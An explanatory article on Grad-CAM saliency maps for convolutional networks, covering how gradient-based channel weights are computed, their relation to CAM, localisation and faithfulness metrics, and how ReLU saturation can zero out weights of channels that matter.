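# Grad-CAM's gradient-based channel weights: saturation, noise and confidence problems in saliency maps

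## What does a Grad-CAM heatmap show?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for showing which parts of an image supported a neural network's decision. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM*. It produces a saliency map, a heatmap over the image that marks the regions said to support a chosen class such as "tiger cat". The method works on an existing network without changing or retraining it and takes only a fraction of a second, which largely explains its popularity.

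### From image to class score

An image enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for colour. A convolutional layer slides small windows of learned weights, called filters, across the grid and computes a weighted sum at each position. The sums from one filter form a new grid, called a channel or feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. $A^k$ denotes the channel from filter $k$, and $A^k_{ij}$ is its value, or activation, at row $i$ and column $j$. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and every few layers a pooling step shrinks the grids. Later layers take the channels of earlier ones as input and respond to larger and more specific patterns, such as parts of objects.

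Convolution and pooling preserve the two-dimensional layout of the image, as Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lecture 5* of Stanford's computer vision course. Fully connected layers at the end compute the scores. Each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so that layout is lost. VGG-16, an Oxford network used as the test case in much of this literature, has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its last convolutional layers produce channels of 14 by 14 cells.

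Grad-CAM reads the channels of one layer, the target layer, which is usually the last convolutional one. Everything the network computes after that layer is the head. The head ends in one number per class, the logit $z_c$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. For a yes-or-no output, the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts a single logit into a probability. The probability $p_c$ is the prediction confidence.

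### Gradients and the first saliency maps

A gradient is the change in a function's output per small change in one of its inputs. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) uses the function $f = (x+y)z$ with $x=-2$, $y=5$ and $z=-4$, so the sum $x+y$ is 3 and the output is −12. If $x$ rises by 0.01, the output moves to −12.04, so the gradient with respect to $x$ is −4. Backpropagation computes this gradient without changing $x$. It starts at the output with a gradient of 1 and works backwards, using the chain rule to multiply the gradient by the slope of each operation. Here the multiplication has slope −4 with respect to the sum and the addition has slope 1 with respect to $x$, which gives −4 × 1 = −4. One backward pass gives the gradient of an output with respect to every number used to compute it.

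The slopes of the ReLU and the sigmoid matter for Grad-CAM. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so it either passes a gradient on unchanged or stops it. The sigmoid has slope $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which peaks at 0.25 and falls below 0.01 once the output reaches 0.99.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned gradients into saliency maps. They start from a linear model, $z_c = w_c^\top I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written as a list of pixel values. Here the size of a weight indicates how important its pixel is. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradients of the logit $z_c$ with respect to the pixels. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, using the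 largest of the values for the three colour channels.

This map ranks pixels by how strongly a small change in each would change the score, not by how much each contributed to it. Even in the linear model, a pixel with a large weight and a value of zero adds nothing to the score but appears bright in the map. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair extent they do. With a segmentation step added, the maps located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a contest on photographs from 1,000 classes, with an error of 46.4%. The winner, which unlike the maps had learned from annotated object positions, had an error of 29.9%. Selvaraju and colleagues objected that pixel-level maps of this kind are detailed but look nearly identical for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph.

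### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, left the pixels alone and worked with the last channels. Their method, class activation mapping or CAM, needs a network with a particular ending. Global average pooling (GAP) first replaces each channel by its mean, and a single linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of the means:

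$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid and $w_k^c$ is the weight that the network has learned for channel $k$ and class $c$. (Zhou and colleagues set the additive constant, the bias, to zero.) The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same logit is also

$$z_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

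and $M_c$, enlarged to the size of the image, is the heatmap.

Suppose there are two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. The first has the value 4 in the top left cell and zero elsewhere. The second has the value 2 in both bottom cells and zero on top. Both have a mean of 1, so with weights of 3 and −1 the logit is 3 − 1 = 2. The map has 12 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right and −2 in each bottom cell, and its mean is also 2. The map thus divides the whole logit among the cells, including the evidence against the class. Pixel gradients are not guaranteed to do this. In both CAM and Grad-CAM, an activation in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, so a bright cell does not mean that only the pixels directly beneath it mattered.

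The exchange of sums works because only an average and one weighted sum separate the channels from the logit. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every channel, and a ReLU and two more layers follow, so no single number $w_k^c$ links a channel to a class. To use CAM on it, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers and the last pooling step with a new convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, a GAP layer and a linear layer with softmax, then trained the result further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The share of images whose top-scoring class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it only to 44.9%.

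The lost accuracy is arguably a smaller problem than the fact that the map explains only the altered network, not why the original VGG-16 called a photograph a hen. Grad-CAM keeps CAM's weighted sum of channels but replaces each learned weight with the average gradient of the logit over that channel, so it works with any head that allows backpropagation. Its heatmap therefore shows where the channels with large positive average gradients were active. Whether the evidence for the class was also there depends on how well an average gradient can replace a learned weight.

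### How researchers score a heatmap

One group of measures compares the map with the object's annotated position. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) defines one of these, localisation error, as the share of images without a correct answer. An answer is correct only if it names the right class and gives a box whose intersection with an annotated box of that class is more than half the area of their union. The top-1 version allows one guess per image and the top-5 version allows five. To get a box from a heatmap, researchers keep the region above some fraction of the map's maximum (20% for Zhou and colleagues, 15% for Selvaraju and colleagues), take the largest connected patch and draw the tightest box around it.

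Localisation error depends on both the map and the classifier, because a wrong class counts as a failure. Selvaraju and colleagues report a top-1 error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and 57.20% for CAM on the modified VGG-16. But the original network misclassified 30.38% of the images and the modified one 33.40%. Subtracting these leaves the images with the right class and a wrong box, which make up about 37.5% of the correctly classified images for Grad-CAM and 35.7% for CAM. Grad-CAM's small lead on this benchmark therefore comes from the better classifier, and CAM's boxes were if anything slightly better. The pointing game is a simpler measure that doesn't require drawing boxes from the map. It counts a hit whenever the map's highest point falls inside the annotated region.

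Other measures use no annotation and run the network again on an altered image. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) proposed two of them in *Grad-CAM++*, which presents a variant of Grad-CAM with a different weighting. They multiply the image by its heatmap, so that little besides the highlighted regions remains visible. Let $p_i$ be the network's confidence in the class on the full image $i$ and $o_i$ its confidence on the masked one. Over $N$ images,

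$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, p_i - o_i)}{p_i}$$

and Average Increase is the percentage of images for which $o_i$ is larger than $p_i$. A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%. A good map has a low Average Drop and a high Average Increase. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured 46.56% and 13.42%. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) lists 66.42% and 5.92% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, so it is safer to compare such figures within a paper than between papers.

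Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels in order of saliency, starting with the brightest in the map, and records the class probability along the way. If the map highlights the pixels that mattered, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. The choice of replacement for missing pixels matters. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because a classifier might mistake an oval patch of restored pixels on a blank canvas for a balloon.

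### Faithfulness and localisation

Faithfulness is how well the map matches what the network used, while localisation is how well it matches the position of the object. The two coincide only when the network relied on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road was part of the reason for the answer "car", a map that marks the road correctly shows what the network used but scores worse on localisation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, concludes that a method that finds object boxes less well may explain the model better.

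Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction on brain scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a network to tell three types of tumour apart on 3,064 scan images from 233 patients, then trained a second with an extra term in its objective. This term pushes the Grad-CAM map of a cropped or flipped scan towards the original scan's map, cropped or flipped in the same way. They did not use the tumour outlines to train either network. The second network's maps agreed better with those outlines. Its pointing game score rose from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the share of the map's total intensity inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Faithfulness did not improve consistently. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third measure, which removes whole regions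 instead of single pixels, stayed at 0.57.

The study is small, with one dataset and one random seed, and the changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the spread between its five data splits. It shows a clear gain in localisation without a clear gain in faithfulness, though faithfulness may still have changed. Its results for pituitary tumours are perhaps more informative. Both networks classified over 94% of them correctly, but the highest point of the map fell on the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Localisation scores cannot show whether the maps are poor or whether they are correct and the network is at fault. The maps may be correct because, as Akter and colleagues point out, earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset is predictable from parts of the scan outside the tumour.

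### The complaints about the gradient

Ten years on, researchers still compare newer methods with Grad-CAM. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers that propose or analyse class activation mapping (CAM) methods, and they call gradient-based methods "the reference point for most CAM research". They list two remaining gaps for Grad-CAM itself, coarse maps and gradient saturation. The maps are coarse because the target layer has a small grid, so they would be coarse with any choice of weights. Saturation concerns the gradient, and the review lists it as a current problem without measuring how often it spoils a map.

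A function is saturated when it has gone flat, so its gradient is close to zero even though the input mattered to the output. A channel that determined the decision could then receive almost no weight. Another complaint is that gradients are noisy. They can change erratically between images that look the same to a person, which may make a channel's weight partly accidental. The literature also tends to conflate two complaints about confidence. The first is that a very confident prediction shrinks the gradient and so weakens the map. The second is "false confidence", which *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) lists beside saturation as a fault of gradient-based methods. It means that a channel has a higher weight than another but a smaller measured effect on the score, which can happen even when the network's confidence is well founded.

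## How does Grad-CAM weight channels without changing the network?

Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged and computes one weight per channel from a backward pass through the head. CAM instead takes its weights from a final layer that VGG-16 does not have. The details of Grad-CAM's calculation determine in which networks saturation or noise can affect the weights.

### The calculation

Grad-CAM first runs a forward pass on the image as usual, which yields the logits and the target layer's channels $A^k$, taken after the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to object parts and still keep the layout of the image. When they moved the target layer towards the input, the maps became progressively worse at locating a tiger cat.

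The user then chooses a class $c$, normally the predicted one, but any other class or any output with a gradient also works, such as a caption or the answer to a question. For a network that answers questions about images, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for several possible colours of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap. They also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The map for "boxer" still marked the dog. Grad-CAM starts from the logit rather than the probability, which matters most when the probability is this close to 0 or 1.

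The backward pass starts with a gradient of 1 at the logit of class $c$ and 0 at all other logits, and it stops at the target layer. It gives one gradient for every cell of every channel, $\partial z_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$. In VGG-16, with 512 channels of 14 by 14 cells, there are about 100,000 such numbers. Grad-CAM reduces them to 512 by averaging over the $Z$ cells of each channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

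The map is the sum of the channels, each multiplied by its weight, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

This grid is the same size as the channels, so software enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring cells. It also rescales the values to the range 0 to 1 for display. The procedure has hardly changed in ten years, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches it in this form.

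Rescaling hides how strong a map was. A map with a maximum of 0.01 looks as bright as one with a maximum of 10, so a class that is absent from the photograph can get a vivid heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues used the maximum before rescaling, which the final picture doesn't show, in a modified pointing game. They computed maps for a network's five top-scoring classes and rejected a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. A correct rejection counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, and c-MWP, an earlier method that passes probabilities down through the network, scored 60.30%.

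Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass per image. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, in 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Score-CAM, which reruns the network for every channel to get its weights, took more than 32 hours on the same task.

### A linear approximation of the head

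Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight $\alpha_k^c$ as a "partial linearization" of the network downstream from the target layer. The phrase refers to a first-order Taylor expansion, the same tool that Simonyan and colleagues applied to pixels. If every activation changes by a small amount $\Delta^k_{ij}$, the logit becomes approximately

$$z_c(A + \Delta) \approx z_c(A) + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, \Delta^k_{ij}$$

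The linearization is partial because it covers only the head and leaves the layers between the image and the target layer nonlinear.

In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues add that the backward pass amounts to a series of matrix products. In VGG-16 the head consists of a pooling step and three fully connected layers, with ReLUs between them. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the weight matrices of the first two fully connected layers and $w_c$ the weights of the last one for class $c$. The gradient of the logit with respect to the pooled activations is then

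$$w_c^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every ReLU that is active on this image and a 0 for every inactive one. Training fixes $W_1$, $W_2$ and $w_c$, but $D_1$ and $D_2$ depend on the image. A channel of VGG-16 can therefore have a large weight for one photograph of a cat and a small or negative weight for another.

The approximation is exact as long as the change is too small to switch any ReLU on or off or to alter which cell the pooling step selects. Removing a whole channel is a large change that may switch many ReLUs, so the approximation is not guaranteed to hold.

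Cai works out what the linear approximation implies for a single cell of the map. Cai treats each grid position, with the activations of all channels there, as a player in a cooperative game whose payoff is the target score. The Shapley value of a player is the amount it adds to the payoff, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. Normally this average is very expensive to compute. In a linear model, however, a position adds the same amount whichever others have joined already, so its Shapley value is simply

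$$\sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM uses the same formula but replaces the gradient at each cell with the channel's average gradient, $\alpha_k^c$. It therefore makes two approximations: it treats the head as linear, and it gives every cell in a channel the same weight. The second discards what *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) calls "the spatial distribution of relevance within the channel". Both approximations are exact for one large family of networks.

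### Where Grad-CAM and CAM coincide

Suppose the head is a GAP layer followed by one linear layer, as CAM requires, so that the logit is the sum of the channel means, each multiplied by its learned weight $w_k^c$. If one activation in channel $k$ rises by 1, the mean of the channel rises by $1/Z$ and the logit by $w_k^c/Z$. It makes no difference which cell it is or how large the activation was, so every cell of the channel has the same gradient:

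$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The average of $Z$ equal numbers is that number, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$. The weighted sum of the channels is then

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} M_c(i,j)$$

where $M_c$ is the CAM heatmap. The factor $1/Z$ is the same for all channels and disappears when the map is rescaled. It comes from the mean in the GAP layer. Zhou and colleagues wrote CAM with a plain sum over the cells, and in that notation $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ exactly. The only other difference is the ReLU, which CAM does not have.

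*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives the same derivation and lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks with this kind of head. The equivalence therefore holds for many of the networks people use Grad-CAM on, provided the target layer is directly before the GAP layer. If the target layer is earlier, the head also includes convolutions and ReLUs, so the gradients depend on the image again.

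In the journal version, Selvaraju and colleagues list identical localisation errors for Grad-CAM and CAM on GoogLeNet, 60.09% for top-1 and 49.34% for top-5. The derivation predicts this match, but the figures add little independent support for it. Zhou and colleagues had already published the same two numbers for GoogLeNet, using boxes drawn at 20% of the map's maximum, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues describe a 15% cut-off. Separate measurements with different cut-offs are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so the Grad-CAM and CAM figures probably come from a single measurement.

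Because of the equivalence, the weights are the same for every image. The backward pass recovers $w_k^c$, a parameter fixed in training, divided by $Z$. Between images, the channels differ only in where and how strongly they are active. On such a network, the gradient of the logit can't saturate in the head or fluctuate between similar images. These problems can affect the weights only if the head is nonlinear, the target layer is earlier, or the target score is something other than the logit.

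*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) presents a network without learned channel weights. The network reserves $R$ channels of the penultimate layer for each class and computes the class score as the mean of their activations. Every channel of the class has the same weight, and all other channels have a weight of zero. The Grad-CAM map is therefore a plain average of the $R$ channels, and a single forward pass produces the maps for all classes without a backward pass.

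### A worked example

Take two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, each active in one cell, and a head with a GAP layer and the weights 2 and −1:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (2, -1)$$

Both channels have a mean of 1, so the logit is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. With $Z = 4$, the gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 in every cell of the first channel and −1/4 = −0.25 in every cell of the second. These are also the channel weights. The weighted sum is

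$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its cells add up to 1, the logit. (The CAM map has 8 and −4 in the same places, and its mean is 1.) Before the ReLU, the map is thus a complete account of the logit, with 2 points of evidence for the class at the top left and 1 point against it at the bottom right.

The ReLU replaces −1 with 0. The remaining map sums to 2, although the logit is 1, and after rescaling it shows a single bright cell. If the second channel had been inactive, the logit would have been 2 and the displayed map would have been the same. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by saying that they want to show only features with a positive influence on the class, and that negative cells probably belong to other classes. This is reasonable for locating the cat, but the ReLU also removes the negative evidence that explains why the score was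 no higher.

Evidence against the class still lowers a cell's value where it overlaps with evidence for the class. If the second channel had also been active at the top left, that cell would have held 2 − 1 = 1. Applying a ReLU to each weighted channel before the sum would have left it at 2. Cai argues for applying the ReLU after the sum, because what matters is the sign of the cell's total contribution. Cai also remarks that the map before the ReLU better deserves to be called the actual explanation, since some regions do lower the score.

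Selvaraju and colleagues recover the discarded part with what they call a counterfactual explanation, which reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, the weighted sum has −2 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right, and the ReLU now leaves only the bottom right cell. This map marks the region whose removal would raise the score, and removing the second channel does raise the logit from 1 to 2.

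### The original evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with CAM mainly on localisation. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a slightly lower top-1 error because its classifier was better. CAM had the lower top-5 error, 45.14% against Grad-CAM's 46.41%, despite its weaker classifier.

CAM's advantage is clearer on AlexNet. The journal version reports a top-1 localisation error of 68.3% for Grad-CAM on the original network, which misclassified 44.2% of the images. Zhou and colleagues report 67.19% for CAM on their modified AlexNet, which misclassified 51.1%. Among correctly classified images, the box was therefore wrong in about 43% of cases for Grad-CAM and 33% for CAM. The figures come from different papers, and retraining alters the channels as well as the head, so the gap may not be due to the weights. Still, the localisation results give no reason to think that an average gradient is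 a better weight than a learned one. Grad-CAM's advantage in this comparison is that it needs no retraining.

Another test in the journal version used heatmaps as a starting point for training a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, the predicted regions reached an average intersection over union of 49.6% with maps from Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16, compared with 44.6% with maps from CAM. Like the box test, this measures only localisation.

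Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion to test faithfulness. They covered one patch of the image at a time and recorded how much the class score fell, which gave them a map of the patches that mattered. They then computed the rank correlation between this map and each heatmap, which is 1 if both put the patches in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, the average was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than earlier methods.

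The ranking supports this, but both correlations are low. Their squares are about 0.06 and 0.04, so a heatmap's ordering of the patches accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in the occlusion ordering. Part of the disagreement may come from the occlusion map, which changes with patch size and relies on unusual inputs, since each image has a patch covered. Covering a patch is also a large change, while a gradient describes the effect of small ones. CAM cannot run on an unmodified VGG-16, so the difference of 0.046 between the correlations may reflect a difference in the networks as well as in how the channels are weighted.

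The paper's studies with human participants provide limited evidence about the channel weights because they tested Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get sharp detail. Participants correctly identified which of two objects the visualization was meant to explain in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. The Grad-CAM map evidently adds information about the class, but these figures do not show whether other channel weights would have added as much.

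### Tests of the design choices

Selvaraju and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time and remeasured the top-1 localisation error. Standard Grad-CAM has an error of 59.65% in these tests, compared with 56.51% in the main result, because they used one crop of each image instead of ten.

| Version | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
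| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Maximum of the gradients instead of the average | 59.96% |
| Guided ReLU in the backward pass | 59.14% |
| Deconvolution ReLU in the backward pass | 83.95% |

Removing the final ReLU raised the error by 15 points. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to confusion between classes, which the negative values indicate. But negative cells fall below the cut-off of 15% of the maximum and would not enter the box, so the increase may well come from the rescaling. In the worked example, rescaling the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1 turns 2, 0, 0 and −1 into 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0. The two neutral cells then exceed the cut-off, and the box grows from one cell to the whole grid. If rescaling caused the increase, the result shows that the ReLU is useful for drawing boxes, but not that negative evidence is meaningless.

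Using absolute gradients reduced the error by 1.5 points, but the maps looked slightly worse. Absolute gradients turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. In the example, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.25, and both active cells would light up. As Selvaraju and colleagues point out, most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the benchmark hardly penalises a map that fails to distinguish between classes.

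Replacing the average with the maximum made a difference of only 0.3 points. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the maximum is less robust to noise, but such a small difference is weak evidence for averaging. On a network with a GAP head, the average and the maximum would be the same because all the gradients in a channel are equal.

The variants in the last two rows change how gradients pass backwards through the ReLUs of the head. The guided version lets a gradient through only if both the gradient and the activation are positive. It located objects slightly better but distinguished less well between classes. The deconvolution version lets every positive gradient through, whatever the activation, and it ruined the maps.

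Localisation error thus barely separates some quite different weightings. Cai's test on ResNet-50 better shows how much the weights matter. It measures Average Drop, the loss of confidence when only the highlighted regions remain visible, and its target score is the logit plus the logarithm of the probability. Average Drop was 67.35% with random weights between −1 and 1, 13.84% with Grad-CAM's weights and 14.27% with Grad-CAM++.

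## When does the gradient vanish although the feature matters?

Grad-CAM's weights come from a linear approximation of the head. This approximation is worst where the head is flat, because a channel there can account for the whole class score and still have a gradient of zero. If the target score is the logit, the flatness must come from the head's own layers, since no softmax or sigmoid follows them.

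### One saturated channel

Take a head that uses a single channel through its mean activation $a$ and computes the logit

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$$

The ReLU is a hidden unit whose output lowers the class logit. When the channel is inactive ($a = 0$), the unit outputs 1 and the logit is 0. As $a$ rises to 1, the unit's output falls to 0 and the logit rises to 1. Above $a = 1$, the unit's output stays at 0, so increasing $a$ further doesn't change the logit.

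At $a = 0.5$ the logit is 0.5 and the slope is 1. Removing the channel lowers the logit by 0.5, which equals the slope times the activation. At $a = 2$ the logit is 1 and the slope is 0. Removing the channel lowers the logit by 1, but the slope times the activation is 0.

Suppose the channel is a 2 by 2 grid with the value 2 in the top left cell and zero elsewhere, so its mean is 0.5. The gradient is 0.25 in every cell, so the channel weight is also 0.25, and the map shows 0.5 in the top left cell, equal to the logit. If the value in that cell rises to 8, the mean becomes 2. All the gradients are then zero and the map is blank, although the logit has doubled to 1.

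Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, to show that gradients violate a property they require, called sensitivity: if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Their example concerns a network's inputs, but the algebra is the same for a channel.

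The zero slope correctly shows that, at $a = 2$, weakening the channel slightly would leave the logit unchanged. The channel's contribution would also be zero if measured from a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, because the logit is 1 at both 1.5 and 2. The slope is misleading only when used to estimate the effect of removing the channel. Grad-CAM maps are easy to read this way because they multiply each weight by the activation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that a gradient times its input is a first-order estimate of the change from a reference of all zeros.

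A blank map would at least alert the user. With several channels, the failure is harder to see. Suppose a second channel feeds the logit directly:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a_1) + 0.1\,a_2$$

With $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$, the logit is 1.1. The first channel contributes 1 and the second 0.1, but their slopes are 0 and 0.1. The map therefore contains only the second channel, which rescaling then raises to full brightness. Saturation distorts the map because it shrinks some channels' weights more than others. If all the weights had shrunk by the same factor, rescaling would have restored the map.

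### Two channels with the same evidence

In the paper just mentioned, Shrikumar and colleagues present DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with a reference activation. They illustrate saturation with two inputs that share one hidden unit. For two channels the logit is

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

At $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit is off, the logit is 1 and both gradients are 0. With activations of 0.4 each, the logit is 0.8, both gradients are 1, and gradient times activation gives each channel 0.4, so the linear approximation fully accounts for the logit. The approximation fails wherever $a_1 + a_2$ exceeds 1, because the channels then supply more evidence than is needed to switch the unit off, and both gradients are 0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), a forerunner of the DeepLIFT paper, identified zero gradients as a problem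 for deconvolutional networks, guided backpropagation and the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

Unlike in the single-channel case, removing either channel alone leaves the logit unchanged at $1 - \text{ReLU}(0) = 1$. Removing both lowers it to 0. Suppose one channel responds to a cat's ears and the other to its whiskers, and either is enough for "cat". Together they produce the entire score, so an equal split of 0.5 each would be reasonable, but neither the gradients nor the removal of one channel at a time gives it.

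### Inactive ReLUs in VGG-16

VGG-16's head has two hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units each between the pooled channels and the logit. A unit that outputs zero for an image passes back no gradient, whatever its weights. *Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016) measured how common this is to find units to delete. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 75.26% of the outputs in the first hidden layer and 74.14% in the second were zero, so on average only about a quarter of the units in each layer pass back any gradient.

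This does not mean that whole channels have zero gradients. A quarter of 4,096 is still about 1,000 units per layer, so a pooled activation can reach the logit by roughly a million active routes, and their effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. A partial loss is more plausible. Suppose a channel acts on the logit both directly and through a saturated unit:

$$y = 0.2\,a + 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$$

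At $a = 2$ the logit is 1.4 and the slope is 0.2. The slope times the activation is 0.4, but removing the channel lowers the logit by the full 1.4. The weight is positive and looks normal, yet the product misses more than two thirds of the channel's contribution.

An inactive unit does not necessarily indicate saturation either. If the channel switched the unit off, alone or together with others, as in the examples above, the zero hides a real contribution. But if the unit was off regardless of the channel, it transmits no influence that the gradient could miss. The percentages from Hu and colleagues include both kinds of unit. Their deletions suggest that many units are idle. They removed the units that were most often off, in several rounds with retraining in between, until the first hidden layer had 1,513 units and the last convolutional layer had 390 channels instead of 512. Top-1 accuracy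 rose from 68.36% to 70.44%. This is only indirect evidence, because retraining may have made up for some of what the deleted units did.

In VGG-16, max pooling also produces zero gradients that are easy to mistake for saturation. The first step of the head keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block of cells. Only the selected cell receives a gradient, so at least three quarters of the gradients in every channel are zero on every image. Zero is the correct gradient for the unselected cells, because a small change to them does not alter the pooled value. These zeros also have little effect on the comparison between channels, since averaging over 196 cells instead of 49 scales every weight equally.

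*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made saturation a standard argument against Grad-CAM. The paper states that gradients tend to vanish because the sigmoid saturates or because of "the zero-gradient region of ReLU function", with visual noise as one consequence. VGG-16, its main test network, has no sigmoid in its head, so only the ReLU point applies when the target score is the logit. The paper supports that point with example heatmaps but does not measure how often a channel that matters has a gradient near zero.

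### Heads that cannot saturate

If only a GAP layer and one linear layer follow the target layer, the logit's gradient is the constant $w_k^c/Z$ and cannot saturate. Doubling a channel doubles its contribution, and removing it lowers the logit by $w_k^c$ times its mean, which equals the sum of that channel's cells in the weighted map. Two channels with the same evidence don't reduce each other's gradients, because the linear layer adds their contributions without an upper limit.

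When Grad-CAM is used on a ResNet, a single fully connected layer usually follows the target layer. Wang and colleagues note that Grad-CAM reduces to CAM in this case, but they do not exempt such networks from their complaint about saturation.

Saturation can occur again if Grad-CAM uses an earlier target layer or a probability as the target score. Even at the last layer, using the values just before the ReLU gives every negative cell a gradient of zero.

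### A test with Ablation-CAM

If saturation harms Grad-CAM, weights obtained without gradients should give better maps on VGG-16 but hardly any improvement on a network with a GAP layer and a linear layer. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) obtains such weights by setting one channel at a time to zero and basing its weight on how far the class score falls. The paper reports better results than Grad-CAM in objective and subjective evaluations, but testing the prediction requires separate results for each kind of head.

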